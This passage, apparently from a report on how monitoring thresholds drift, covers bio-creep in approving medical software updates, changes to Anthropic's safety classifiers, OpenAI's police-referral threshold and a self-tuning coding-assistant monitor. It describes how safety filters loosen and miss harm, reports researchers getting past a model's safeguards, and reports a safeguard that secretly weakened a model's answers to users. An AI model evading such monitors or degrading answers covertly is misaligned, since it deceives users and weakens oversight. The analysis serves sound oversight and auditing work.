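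If the margin is 1 percentage point and the company compares each version with the one before, ten updates can reduce the share of blockages caught from 87% to 77%. The software would then miss 23 of every 100 blockages instead of 13, although no update lost more than the permitted point. With a margin of ε, n updates can lose up to n × ε, and the test sets no limit on n. If the company compared every version with the original instead, the total loss would stay within 1 point, apart from occasional errors in testing.

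Larger tests don't solve the problem. Suppose that each update has a true loss of half a point, and that the old and new versions disagree on 4% of patients with blockages. In a test on 2,000 such patients, the update has about a 30% chance of passing, because the uncertainty is large compared with the margin. In a test on 20,000, it has about a 97% chance. The larger test is working correctly, since a loss of half a point is within the margin. Extra data makes it easier to confirm that each loss is small, but doesn't measure the total loss across updates.

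Feng and colleagues study a stricter standard for products with more than one measure of accuracy, which requires a new version to be non-inferior on every measure and better on at least one. Bio-creep can still occur if updates alternate which measure improves and which gets worse. In the table below, each update loses 2.5 points on one measure and gains 1.25 on the other, and the non-inferiority margin is 5 points.

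| Version | Blockages caught | Other scans that raise no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.00% | 80.00% |
| Update 1 | 77.50% | 81.25% |
| Update 2 | 78.75% | 78.75% |
| Update 3 | 76.25% | 80.00% |
| Update 4 | 77.50% | 77.50% |

Every update improves something and stays well within the margin, but after every two updates the product is worse on both measures than it was before them.

Raising a threshold makes the same kind of trade, with more misses in return for fewer false alarms. In the running example, each of the five steps from 1.5 to 2.0 stays within a 5-point margin if the operators compare it with the previous setting. If they compared it with the original setting, they would have to stop at the second step, because misses would already be up 5.3 points.

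### Six ways to approve updates

In 2019 the FDA proposed letting companies update medical software by themselves, following a procedure agreed in advance. It didn't specify how the procedure should decide which updates were good enough, so Feng and colleagues simulated six policies:

- **Never update:** keep the first version.
- **Approve everything:** switch to each new version without a test.
- **Compare with the latest:** test each new version against the one now in use.
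- **Compare with the baseline:** test each new version against the first one.
- **Fixed error budget:** test each new version against every version approved so far, and limit the expected number of mistakes.
- **Growing error budget:** do the same, but allow more risk after proven improvements.

The software in the simulations classified patients as sick or healthy. The margin was 5 points for both the share of sick patients the software caught and the share of healthy patients it correctly cleared. A simulated company proposed a new version in each round, and the researchers ran each simulation 50 times.

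In one simulation, they tried to cause bio-creep. Over 200 rounds, the company proposed versions that traded a 2.5-point loss on one measure for a 1.25-point gain on the other, as in the table above. In another, which they considered more realistic, new versions improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of getting worse and ten of getting better. The table gives average results.

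| Policy | Steady decline: updates approved | Steady decline: sick patients caught at the end | Ups and downs: updates approved | Ups and downs: sick patients caught at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% |
| Approve everything | all | no better than guessing | 98 | 71.1% |
| Compare with the latest | 8.9 | 71.5% | 2.7 | 80.1% |
| Compare with the baseline | 1.2 | 77.9% | 42.4 | 74.9% |
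| Fixed error budget | 1.0 | 77.8% | 1.9 | 79.9% |
| Growing error budget | 0.9 | 77.7% | 1.9 | 79.9% |

When the company compared each new version with the latest one, both measures fell by roughly 7 points over about nine updates. Feng and colleagues call an approval bad if the new version fails the standard when compared with even one previously approved version. In the worst stretch of about 15 rounds, comparing with the latest version led to 1.18 bad approvals on average. Comparing with the baseline led to 0.06, and the two error budgets led to none.

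The baseline comparison did much worse in the simulation where some updates improved the product and others made it worse. Once the product was well ahead of the first version, even a large step backwards could pass. A fixed baseline limits the loss from the starting point but does not protect later gains. Comparing with the latest version worked best here, slightly ahead of the error budgets. Feng and colleagues attribute its lead to less strict tests, which accept a higher chance of error.

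These results show that bio-creep can happen under a sensible-looking rule, but not how common it is, because the researchers chose how bad the proposals would be. A real company may still propose worse versions without meaning to, for example by using fewer measurements to make the product cheaper or by repeatedly tuning the software to the same training data. Feng and colleagues also point to less innocent motives from the history of drugs and devices, such as changing a product so often that competitors can't compare theirs with it.

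### How the two error budgets work

Both error-budget policies protect the baseline and the later gains by comparing a new version with every version approved before it. The fixed budget, which Feng and colleagues call aACP-BAC, works as follows:

1. The company proposes a new version and says how many rounds it is willing to wait for a decision.
2. The policy assigns the version an error allowance, which is the highest acceptable chance of approving it by mistake.
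3. As new patient data arrive, the policy tests the version against all the approved versions, from oldest to newest. If another version wins approval in the meantime, the policy adds a comparison with that one.
4. The testing stops at the first comparison the version fails. The policy can repeat it with more data until the waiting time runs out.
5. The version replaces the one in use only if it passes every comparison.

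The allowances within a moving window of rounds can't add up to more than a fixed total. In the simulations, the window was 15 rounds and the total was 0.2, so the expected number of bad approvals in any window was at most 0.2. When a test drops out of the window, its allowance becomes available again.

The proof relies on the order of the comparisons. A bad version should fail at least one of them, so it can be approved only if it passes the first one it should have failed. The chance of that is at most the version's allowance, however many comparisons come later. The sum of the allowances in the window is therefore an upper limit on the expected number of bad approvals.

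The growing budget (aACP-BABR) keeps a separate list of benchmarks. A benchmark is an approved version that has proved better than the previous benchmark on every measure, with no margin. If the company has added B benchmarks within the window, the allowances can total at most 0.2 × (1 + B), so three new benchmarks would raise the limit from 0.2 to 0.8. The policy counts benchmarks instead of approvals because a company could collect approvals by switching back and forth between two nearly equal versions. The guarantee is looser because it limits bad approvals in proportion to proven improvements.

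Both policies slow down good updates. Splitting the fixed budget of 0.2 evenly over 15 proposals gives each an allowance of about 1.3%, compared with 5% in the simpler tests. At that stricter level, a single comparison needs about 50% more data to give a good update the same 80% chance of passing.

Feng and colleagues measured the delay in two simulations where the new versions were mostly improvements. The figures are the share of sick patients caught, averaged over the whole simulation.

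| Policy | Retraining on more and more data | Large improvement in every proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 57.4% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | 92.2% | 79.0% |
| Compare with the latest | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| Fixed error budget | 82.5% | 75.3% |
| Growing error budget | 82.5% | 75.7% |

The error budgets scored 1.4 to 1.8 points lower than testing against the latest version only. The gap from approving everything was much larger, at nearly 10 points in the retraining simulation, but most of it came from requiring any test at all. The policies that allowed updates finished within about a point of one another in both simulations. The paper's text reports a 4% gap between final versions in the simulation with large improvements, but its results table shows almost none. The error budgets therefore mainly delayed improvements. Refusing an update did little lasting harm because a later version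 usually included the same improvement.

That seems a reasonable trade-off, but the guarantees depend on favourable conditions. They also cover only a limited window, so bad approvals can still build up over many years. An unlimited window would eventually use up the budget and block nearly every update. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

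The policies also need accurate, representative data on how each version performs, which can be hard to get. One cancer blood test the researchers discuss is checked against whether a doctor diagnoses cancer within 30 months, and the test result itself may affect who gets examined.

The guarantees also assume that the patient population stays the same, or at least that a version that is better today will stay better. When Feng and colleagues simulated versions whose relative performance kept reversing, updates that looked good at the time passed under the fixed error budget but soon performed badly. The updated software ended up catching 63.3% of sick patients, compared with 77.3% for the version that was never updated.

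### When the patients change too

Leaving software unchanged isn't safe if patients, treatments or equipment change. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, addresses this problem with an algorithm that learns which approval policy suits the data. The algorithm relies on the software being able to decline to make a prediction and refer the patient to a human expert. Feng gives each refusal a fixed penalty on the same scale as the penalty for a wrong prediction.

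The algorithm runs several approval strategies side by side. One always refuses to predict, one approves every update, and others test updates with different degrees of caution. Each round has four steps:

1. The company proposes a new version.
2. Each strategy decides how much to rely on each version and how often to refuse. It can't use a version whose estimated penalty, including a margin for uncertainty, is too far above the cost of refusing.
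3. The algorithm combines these decisions, giving more weight to strategies that have done well.
4. New patient data arrive with the correct answers, and the algorithm multiplies each strategy's weight by e^(−λL), where L is the strategy's average penalty in that round and λ controls how fast the algorithm learns. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

λ averaged 1.6 in the simulations. At that speed, if two strategies started with equal weight, one with an average penalty of 0.1 would have about five times the weight of one with an average penalty of 0.2 after ten rounds.

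Feng proves that the expected average penalty stays below the penalty for refusing plus a chosen margin, even if the company proposes bad updates. The proof requires a known limit on how much the data can change between rounds. In the simulations the margin was 60% of the penalty for refusing, so if that penalty were 0.10, the expected average would be no higher than 0.16. Because the guarantee covers only the average, the software can still do worse in some periods if it does better in others. The proof also assumes that the penalty for refusing is constant, although busy experts may take longer or make more mistakes when the software sends them more patients.

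No single strategy did best in all four of Feng's simulations. Repeated testing worked well when the patient population was stable but badly when the data shifted each time the test approved an update. The version of the learning algorithm that chose among 12 strategies matched or beat the best of the four simpler strategies in every simulation.

Feng also tested software that predicted deaths in hospital, using real records of more than 40,000 intensive-care patients from 2009 to 2019. A simulated company retrained the software every three months on the previous two years of data. Without updates, the average penalty rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over the decade. Approving every update gave the lowest average penalty, about 0.075, while the learning algorithm and repeated testing both stayed around 0.08. In a second experiment, software predicted the star ratings of Yelp reviews from their text.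 Without updates, its average error grew from 0.85 to 1.15 stars. Repeated testing did best, and the learning algorithm came close.

These experiments are better evidence for updating software than for bio-creep, since retraining improved accuracy in both. The hospital data probably understate the effect of change over time, because the dates in the records were shifted at random within a year to protect privacy. The companies and their updates were still simulated. At the time, the FDA hadn't approved any medical software that kept learning after its release, so Feng had no record of real updates to study. Neither paper measures a commercial product's accuracy from one update to the next, so we can't tell from them how often bio-creep happens in practice.

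### Which version the FDA compares with

Many medical devices reach the American market through a 510(k), a notification in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. After clearance, the company needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and for a major change in the device's intended use. It can make smaller changes without a new 510(k) if it documents them.

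FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) covers how companies should account for those smaller changes. After each change, a company should compare the device with the version in its most recently cleared 510(k). If the combined effect of all the changes since then could be significant, the company should submit a new 510(k). When it makes several changes at once, it should assess them both separately and together. The guidance isn't binding, but the underlying requirement to notify the FDA is. The FDA still listed the guidance as final in June 2026.

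This comparison would catch the ten one-point losses if the company applied it honestly. If the company considers a total loss of more than 3 points significant, the fourth update would exceed that limit, even though it scores only 1 point lower than the third. Significant improvements count too, much as nuclear operators count corrections in both directions.

The weak point is the word "significant", which the FDA acknowledges that it and manufacturers have sometimes interpreted differently. The guidance gives no general figure for how much lost accuracy counts as significant, and the company makes the first judgment about whether a change could be. If it concludes that a change could be significant, it can't use good test results to overrule that conclusion, but an unexpected result should make it reconsider a decision not to submit.

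For laboratory tests, the specifications a company has to consider can include the cut-off, the threshold between a positive and a negative result. Moving the cut-off may therefore require a new 510(k) if the effect could be significant. A change that only returns the software to its cleared specifications usually doesn't need one, so it is easier to undo drift than to add to it.

Once the FDA clears a new 510(k), the new version becomes the baseline for assessing later changes. But the agency can review the accumulated changes first. The company should describe earlier changes in the new submission, even those that didn't require their own 510(k), if they concern details that a first submission would have included.

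### Planning updates in advance

Since December 2022, federal law has allowed the FDA to approve some future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Once the agency authorizes the plan, the company can make the changes it covers without a new submission for each one.

The current guidance for software that uses AI, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), calls for a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their impact. FDA's December 2024 edition of the same guidance explains these parts in more detail:

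- **Description of modifications:** what the company intends to change, and the specifications that the changed device should meet.
- **Modification protocol:** how the company will manage data, retrain the software, evaluate its performance and release updates. It includes the acceptance criteria, which the company has to set in advance.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the planned changes, and how the company will reduce the risks.

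The 2024 edition also recommends keeping the test data independent of the data used for training and tuning, and generally collecting the two at different sites. The plan can cover updates that people install as well as those the software makes automatically.

Bio-creep can happen even when a company exactly follows a plan it wrote in advance. If the acceptance criteria let each version lose 1 point compared with the previous one, ten updates could lose 10 points. Comparing each version with the one the FDA authorized would limit the loss to 1 point. Adding a comparison with the best version so far would also protect later improvements. The FDA reviews the criteria before any of the updates exist, so its reviewers can easily insist on both comparisons.

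The law also limits how far a decline can spread from one product to another. Suppose the FDA clears a program that catches 87% of blockages, and updates under its plan later reduce that to 84%. A competitor that seeks clearance by showing equivalence to the program must compare its product with the original 87% version. According to *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025), a summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr, a later version can also serve as the comparison if the FDA has separately cleared that version.

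## Safety classifiers and reporting thresholds at AI companies, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, changed the safety filters on one line of models at least five times between June and the autumn of 2026. It expected more false alarms from the first two changes, and the later ones cut them sharply. Anthropic has published several figures for that drop but fewer for misses, so outsiders can't fully check whether the filters still catch as much as they did. In the Guam and U.S. Bank cases, by contrast, investigators eventually worked out what the monitors had missed.

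OpenAI changed its threshold for how dangerous a ChatGPT user must seem before the company contacts the police. The new criteria cover more cases, and much of the pressure for them came from one publicly known case that the company had failed to report.

### How a safety classifier works

A safety classifier is a small AI system that checks the requests people send to a larger model, and the model's answers, for dangerous content. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When a classifier flags a request or answer, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback, and the user sees a notice. A false alarm therefore usually means the user gets a weaker answer rather than a refusal.

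The cybersecurity check has two stages, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes for the later Fable 5.1. A probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes on only what looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then helps decide whether to block the conversation. The biology classifier is trained on written rules about which topics to allow, so staff can change what it blocks by editing the rules and retraining it, without changing a numerical threshold.

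According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin catches harmful requests that look almost innocent. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards), because a minor jailbreak may only unlock requests inside the margin.

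Engineers at nuclear plants leave a margin for the same reason, but they calculate theirs from the measured errors of their instruments. Anthropic illustrates its margin with diagrams and doesn't give its size, so readers can learn that the margin grew or shrank, but not by how much.

### Wider filters in June and July

Anthropic chose a wide safety margin at launch so that it could release Fable 5 quickly. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The company therefore blocked almost all biology questions, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. Across all topics, the classifiers raised alarms, correct or false, in fewer than 5% of sessions.

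Outside testers mostly looked for harmful requests that the classifiers missed. Participants in a bug bounty (a program that pays people to find flaws) spent over 1,000 hours testing and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Another outside partner sent Fable 5 single requests for help with cyberattacks, and the model complied with none. Quartz (2026) also lists the US government among the testers.

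*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* tests how often the classifier made the opposite error, blocking harmless multiple-choice questions from academic subjects. According to the paper, any measured rate may soon be out of date because Anthropic can retune the classifier on its own servers without changing the model.

The first change came within days. When users asked for help building cutting-edge AI models, another Fable 5 safeguard deliberately weakened the model's answers without telling them. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that researchers and developers objected within hours, after reading about the safeguard in the model's 319-page system card. On 10 June Anthropic apologised and promised to make it visible.

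Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation for hiding a safeguard. The company said a visible safeguard takes longer to build because users can probe it for weak points, so it has to be more robust. It said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly, with very few false alarms, and warned that users might see more false alarms after it made the safeguard visible. Anthropic had estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but it didn't say how much of that traffic was harmless.

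While the safeguard was hidden, users couldn't complain about false alarms because they didn't know they had received weaker answers. The visible version will probably raise more false alarms, but Anthropic is more likely to learn about them.

The second change followed a government order. The US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and on 12 June it placed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

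The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that less capable models, including some from other companies, could do the same. It considered this a borderline case of the kind its safety margin is meant to block, involving only routine defensive work. Even so, it trained a new cybersecurity classifier to block the behaviour and restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

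The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but this figure does not cover harmful requests in general. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests, without saying how many more. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but the announcement includes no results from their tests.

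### Fewer false alarms from August

Anthropic had said at launch that it would reduce false alarms, and on 7 August it announced a new biology classifier. In the company's own tests, the new classifier cut fallbacks on biology questions by about 85%. Staff had rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, with comments from experts inside and outside the company, then used the rules to produce new training data and retrained the classifier. People asking about symptoms or lab results should now see far fewer fallbacks. The classifier still blocks work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, which can serve both medicine and weapons.

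Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. In its diagram, the boundary moves closer to those requests, so the company gave up part of its safety margin. But it also says the classifier has become better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. If so, false alarms could fall without any rise in misses.

In the running example, the monitor's original threshold of 1.5 produces false alarms on 6.7% of harmless cases. Cutting those false alarms by 85% through the threshold alone would mean raising it to about 2.33, which would increase misses from 15.9% to 43% of harmful cases. If the operators also retrained the model so that the average scores of harmful and harmless cases were 3.3 apart instead of 2.5, the monitor would miss about 17% at the new threshold, close to the original rate. If the averages were 3.5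 apart, it would miss 12%. False alarms fall by 85% in all three cases, so that figure alone doesn't show whether the classifier became better or just laxer.

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer per session on cybersecurity. The 85% figure probably repeats the August improvement, because Anthropic says Fable 5.1 has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. The reductions addressed a common complaint from developers. Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

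Part of the drop in cybersecurity interventions came from a change in policy. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities but still blocks the same search in compiled programs. Anthropic reasons that attackers often lack the source code, while defenders usually have it. The distinction is sensible, but some requests that used to count as correct alarms are now allowed. This part of the drop isn't an improvement in accuracy, and the new definition of harm makes the miss rates before and after the change hard to compare.

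Anthropic also said that it had chosen a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at cyberattacks, but that it expected fewer false alarms than at Fable 5's launch. A wider margin can still produce fewer false alarms if the classifier has improved. To check for false alarms, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5 did, but more than Claude Opus 5, which is less tightly guarded.

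Anthropic published more about misses this time. Fable 5.1's classifiers got a top score on the company's own collection of harmful cybersecurity requests, which is evidence that they catch similar requests but not that they catch harder ones. For a separate test on searching for vulnerabilities, Anthropic took examples from traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged, so the test excludes anything the probes missed.

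Three outside organisations also tried to get past the cybersecurity safeguards:

- **Trajectory Labs** spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests, but never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. It reported 11 possible failures. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that they involved requests its policy allows.
- **10a Labs** sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon.
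- **Gray Swan** used an automated attacker to ask 200 harmful or dual-use questions, and got useful information on two of them.

The first two had tested earlier Claude models on the same tasks. Anthropic also ran the latest version of its automated attack test on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and found them about equally robust. These repeated tests are some evidence that the cybersecurity safeguards hadn't become much weaker by September.

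Another reduction came in the autumn, when Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's first trials on its own products, according to Le Goff in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %*. If this cut and the earlier 60% cut applied to the same requests, 100 interventions would have fallen to 40 and then to 18, a total drop of 82%. The two figures probably cover different users and products, so the real total could be quite different. The separate announcements don't provide that total, which is needed to know how far the filters have moved since launch.

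### Which figures would settle the question

The figures on false alarms and blocks mostly describe broad use of the models, while the figures on misses come from narrower tests.

| Change in 2026 | Published on false alarms or blocks | Published on misses |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, 9 June | Alarms of all kinds in under 5% of sessions | No successes in one partner's single-request cyberattack test |
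| Hidden safeguard made visible, June | More expected, no figure | No figure |
| New cybersecurity classifier, 1 July | More expected, no figure | Under 1% for one technique |
| New biology classifier, 7 August | About 85% fewer fallbacks | No figure |
| Fable 5.1, 1 September | Roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions for some users | Top score on Anthropic's own test, plus outside attack tests |
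| Fable 5.2, autumn | About 55% fewer blocks | No figure in Le Goff's report |

None of this shows that the classifiers are miscalibrated. Anthropic started from a very wide margin, said in advance that it would narrow it, and retrained its classifiers instead of just raising a threshold. As with most monitors, the pressure to loosen them comes mainly from false alarms, but that doesn't show that Anthropic gave in to it. The biggest gap in the evidence is in biology, where the company announced its largest cut and named no outside tester.

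The most useful figure would be the number of harmful requests that the new classifier allows but the old one would have blocked. To estimate it, Anthropic could run the same traffic through both classifiers and have experts review a sample of the requests that only the new one allows. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days for safety purposes, so it could do this for recent requests.

That comparison wouldn't reveal harmful requests that both classifiers miss. To estimate those, Anthropic would have to review a sample of traffic that neither flagged. It could also publish the share of fallbacks that were false alarms and each version's miss rate on one fixed set of harmful requests, starting with the launch version. Miss rates by topic might help attackers find weak points, which is a fair reason to withhold them, but an overall rate checked by an outside tester would reveal much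 less.

Anthropic has published error rates for a different monitor, which asks Claude to assess each conversation after answering. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that on Fable 5 the monitor catches 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The monitor flags conversations for later review but doesn't block them. These figures measure how well the monitor matches the classifier, so they don't count harmful conversations that both miss.

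Reviews of a company's documents can't fill the gap either. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes an outside assessment of how transparent and verifiable the launch system card was. The reviewers compared it with earlier cards and with those of OpenAI and Google, but didn't set out to test the models.

### OpenAI's threshold for contacting the police

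In February 2026, a mass shooting took place in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company's automated monitor had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers. The company banned the account but didn't find "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral to the police. The miss therefore happened at a second threshold, which people applied. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes an earlier OpenAI statement with a similar test, "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others".

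O'Leary wrote that the criteria had since become more flexible. OpenAI can now refer a user who may pose a risk of imminent violence even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing in a conversation. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which OpenAI published in April, says that the company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The danger still has to be imminent and credible, but reviewers no longer need to find explicit planning.

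The shooting was only part of the reason for the change. In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary said OpenAI had begun refining the criteria "several months ago", before the shooting, with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. She didn't distinguish those revisions from any later ones. After meeting Canadian ministers, the company promised to keep strengthening the criteria, set up direct contacts with Canadian police, and periodically assess the thresholds of its automated systems. It also promised to get better at detecting banned users who return, because the shooter had used a second account that OpenAI discovered only after the shooter's name became public. Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* reports that the Canadian government had threatened to regulate chatbots if companies couldn't show they had proper safeguards.

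O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the banned account under the new criteria. The criteria should at least do that, since OpenAI changed them in response to that case. As with the classifier that Anthropic trained against one reported technique, catching a known miss doesn't show how the change affects other cases. OpenAI could learn more by applying the new criteria to the other accounts it banned for violent activity in 2025 and counting how many more it would have referred.

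Some of those referrals would be mistakes. OpenAI points out that people discuss violence in fiction, history, politics and their own lives, and that automated systems may detect a warning sign without fully capturing the user's intent. It says trained staff review flagged conversations in context, investigate the most serious ones further and consult mental health experts on difficult cases. These steps should prevent many false reports, but neither document states how many referrals were made or what share were unfounded.

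Even a very low error rate could produce many false reports, because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. If 100 out of 100 million users were planning an attack, and OpenAI wrongly reported one in 100,000 harmless users, the police would receive about 1,000 false reports and at most 100 true ones. These numbers are invented, but they show why a company can't judge the new threshold only by the attacks it might have prevented. A false report exposes someone's private conversations to the police and may bring officers to their door.

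With police referrals, misses are easier to see than false alarms. A shooting by a user OpenAI had already banned became international news, but OpenAI may never learn that a person it reported was harmless. Users can appeal a ban, which gives the company a chance to discover a mistake, but OpenAI describes no similar process for police referrals. If complaints about misses drive future changes, the threshold could drift until OpenAI reports too many people.

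### Monitors that tune themselves

Some monitors use feedback to adjust themselves. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a program that warns an AI coding assistant when a session may be drifting from the user's instructions. It compares each prompt with short texts that describe good habits and known mistakes. If the prompt is closer to the mistakes, it adds a warning for the assistant to read.

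Each text has a weight, normally 1.0 at the start. Users can label a warning as correct or false, and the program then updates the weight of each mistake pattern that contributed to it:

new weight = old weight × 0.7^(false alarms) × 1.1^(correct alarms)

One false alarm cuts a pattern's weight by 30%, and a correct one raises it by 10%. About four correct alarms are needed to offset one false alarm, since 0.7 × 1.1⁴ is 1.02. A pattern keeps its weight only if about 79% of its labelled alarms are correct. A pattern with three correct alarms out of every four loses about 7% of its weight with each set of four. In the running example, where only one alarm in 80 is true, a rule like this would quickly push every pattern to its minimum weight.

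The program also adds each prompt that caused a false alarm as an example of good behaviour, and each prompt that caused a correct alarm as an example of a mistake. A false alarm therefore makes similar warnings less likely in two ways. Users can label only the warnings they receive, so misses provide no evidence that a weight is too low.

As a safeguard, Wang keeps every weight between 0.05 and 2.0, so the program never deletes a pattern completely. But nine false alarms are enough to lower a pattern's weight from 1.0 to the minimum, and it would then need 32 correct alarms to return to 1.0. At 0.05, the pattern would have little effect on the score, which uses only the three patterns with the highest weighted match. As a separate safeguard, the program issues a warning if a prompt matches any single mistake closely enough, apparently regardless of the pattern's weight.

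The other safeguard is an evaluation gate. Before accepting an update, the program tests the old and new sets of patterns on 100 artificial prompts, half of them examples of mistakes. It measures how often a randomly chosen mistake gets a worse score than a randomly chosen good prompt (the AUC). It accepts the update only if the AUC rises by more than 0.005, rejects it if the AUC falls by more than 0.01, and labels anything in between "marginal". Because half of the prompts are known mistakes, the gate can detect some of the damage that user feedback would never reveal. It is also stricter than a non-inferiority test, since an update has to raise the AUC to pass.

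The gate relies on the AUC, which measures only how well the program ranks prompts, not how many mistakes it catches at the threshold in use. An update could improve the ranking while making all the scores look safer, so that fewer mistakes trigger a warning. The test is also small. With 50 prompts of each kind there are 2,500 pairs, so an update can pass by ranking 13 more of them correctly. Wang had already used errors on the same 100 prompts to write ten of the mistake patterns, and acknowledges that this inflates the program's score on those prompts. Wang has tried the feedback loop only on artificial alerts, so there is no evidence yet of how the weights would change with real users.

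## How to detect accumulated drift

A team can look for accumulated drift in five ways, none of which catches everything. It can compare the monitor's current settings with the approved ones, rerun every version on the same test cases, review a sample of cases that raised no alarm, insert test cases into live operation, or track error rates with statistics designed for continuous use. The early methods take little effort, while the later ones need more and more cases whose true status someone has checked.

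### Compare the settings with the approved ones

This check requires only a baseline record and access to the live system. The team lists everything that affects whether an alarm goes off, including the threshold, excluded areas, muting rules, caps and the number of readings required, and compares each item with the baseline. At Guam, this would have revealed the missing coverage.

If the monitor has a cap, the team should also record the lowest score that raised an alarm each month, since that is the effective threshold.

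The share of cases that raise an alarm is another easy check. In the running example, it falls from 6.8% to 2.3% when the threshold rises from 1.5 to 2.0. But a drop in alarms could also mean there was less to find.

This method does not detect changes to the score itself, such as those caused by a correction or a retrained model. Physical instruments have a similar weakness, so nuclear technicians record each instrument's actual behavior at every calibration.

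### Rerun every version on a frozen reference set

A frozen reference set is a fixed collection of labelled cases that the team does not use for tuning. Running a version of the monitor on this set measures the combined effect of changes to the score and the threshold. The team should compare the result with the baseline's result, not the previous version's.

Suppose a team tests on 200 harmful cases. If the true miss rate is 15.9%, the measured rate has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 2.6 percentage points. Each of the five 0.1 steps in the running example changes the miss rate by about that much. Comparing two versions is even less certain if the team collects new cases for each, because both measurements contain chance errors.

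| Thresholds compared | Change in miss rate | Standard error, new cases each time | Standard error, same cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.6 | 2.5 points | 3.8 points | 1.1 points |
| 1.9 and 2.0 | 3.4 points | 4.5 points | 1.3 points |
| 1.5 and 2.0 | 15.0 points | 4.2 points | 2.5 points |

When each measurement uses new cases, a single step is about 0.7 standard errors, while the total change is about 3.6. A one-sided test with a 5% false-positive rate would detect the first step about 17% of the time and the total change about 97% of the time.

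Testing both versions on the same cases makes the comparison much more precise. If only the threshold has changed, the higher threshold misses every case the lower one missed, plus the harmful cases with scores in between. The step from 1.5 to 1.6 adds about five misses among the 200 cases on average, and the chance that it adds none is under 1%. The advantage is smaller after retraining, because the new model will catch some cases that the old one missed. If it newly misses 5% of harmful cases and newly catches 2.5%, the standard error of the difference in miss rates is 1.9 percentage points.

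More precise testing doesn't make the previous version a good baseline, though, because each step would still look acceptably small.

The team should run the reference cases through the whole system, including its exclusions and muting rules. Testing only the scoring model could miss a problem like the one at Guam. A cap needs a separate check because its effect depends on how much live traffic competes for the same alarms.

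### Sample below the threshold

A reference set contains only the kinds of harm that somebody collected. To look for other kinds, reviewers have to examine real cases that raised no alarm.

If harm is rare, reviewers can learn little about how often it is missed from a small sample. Suppose they check 300 randomly chosen unflagged cases and find no harmful ones. If 1% of all unflagged cases were harmful, they would still have about a 5% chance of finding none, so they can't confidently rule out a rate near 1%. At that rate, 100,000 unflagged cases would include 1,000 misses.

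In the running example, the original monitor misses only 16 harmful cases among about 93,000 unflagged ones. Reviewers would have to read about 5,900 unflagged cases, on average, to find one. A random sample of a few hundred can therefore rule out a very large number of misses, but it can't measure a rise from 16 to 31.

Reviewers can find more misses by sampling more heavily near the threshold. Suppose the threshold is now 2.0, and they check 1,000 cases from each of three score bands.

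| Score | Unflagged cases | True number of misses | Misses found in 1,000 | Weight per miss | Estimated misses |
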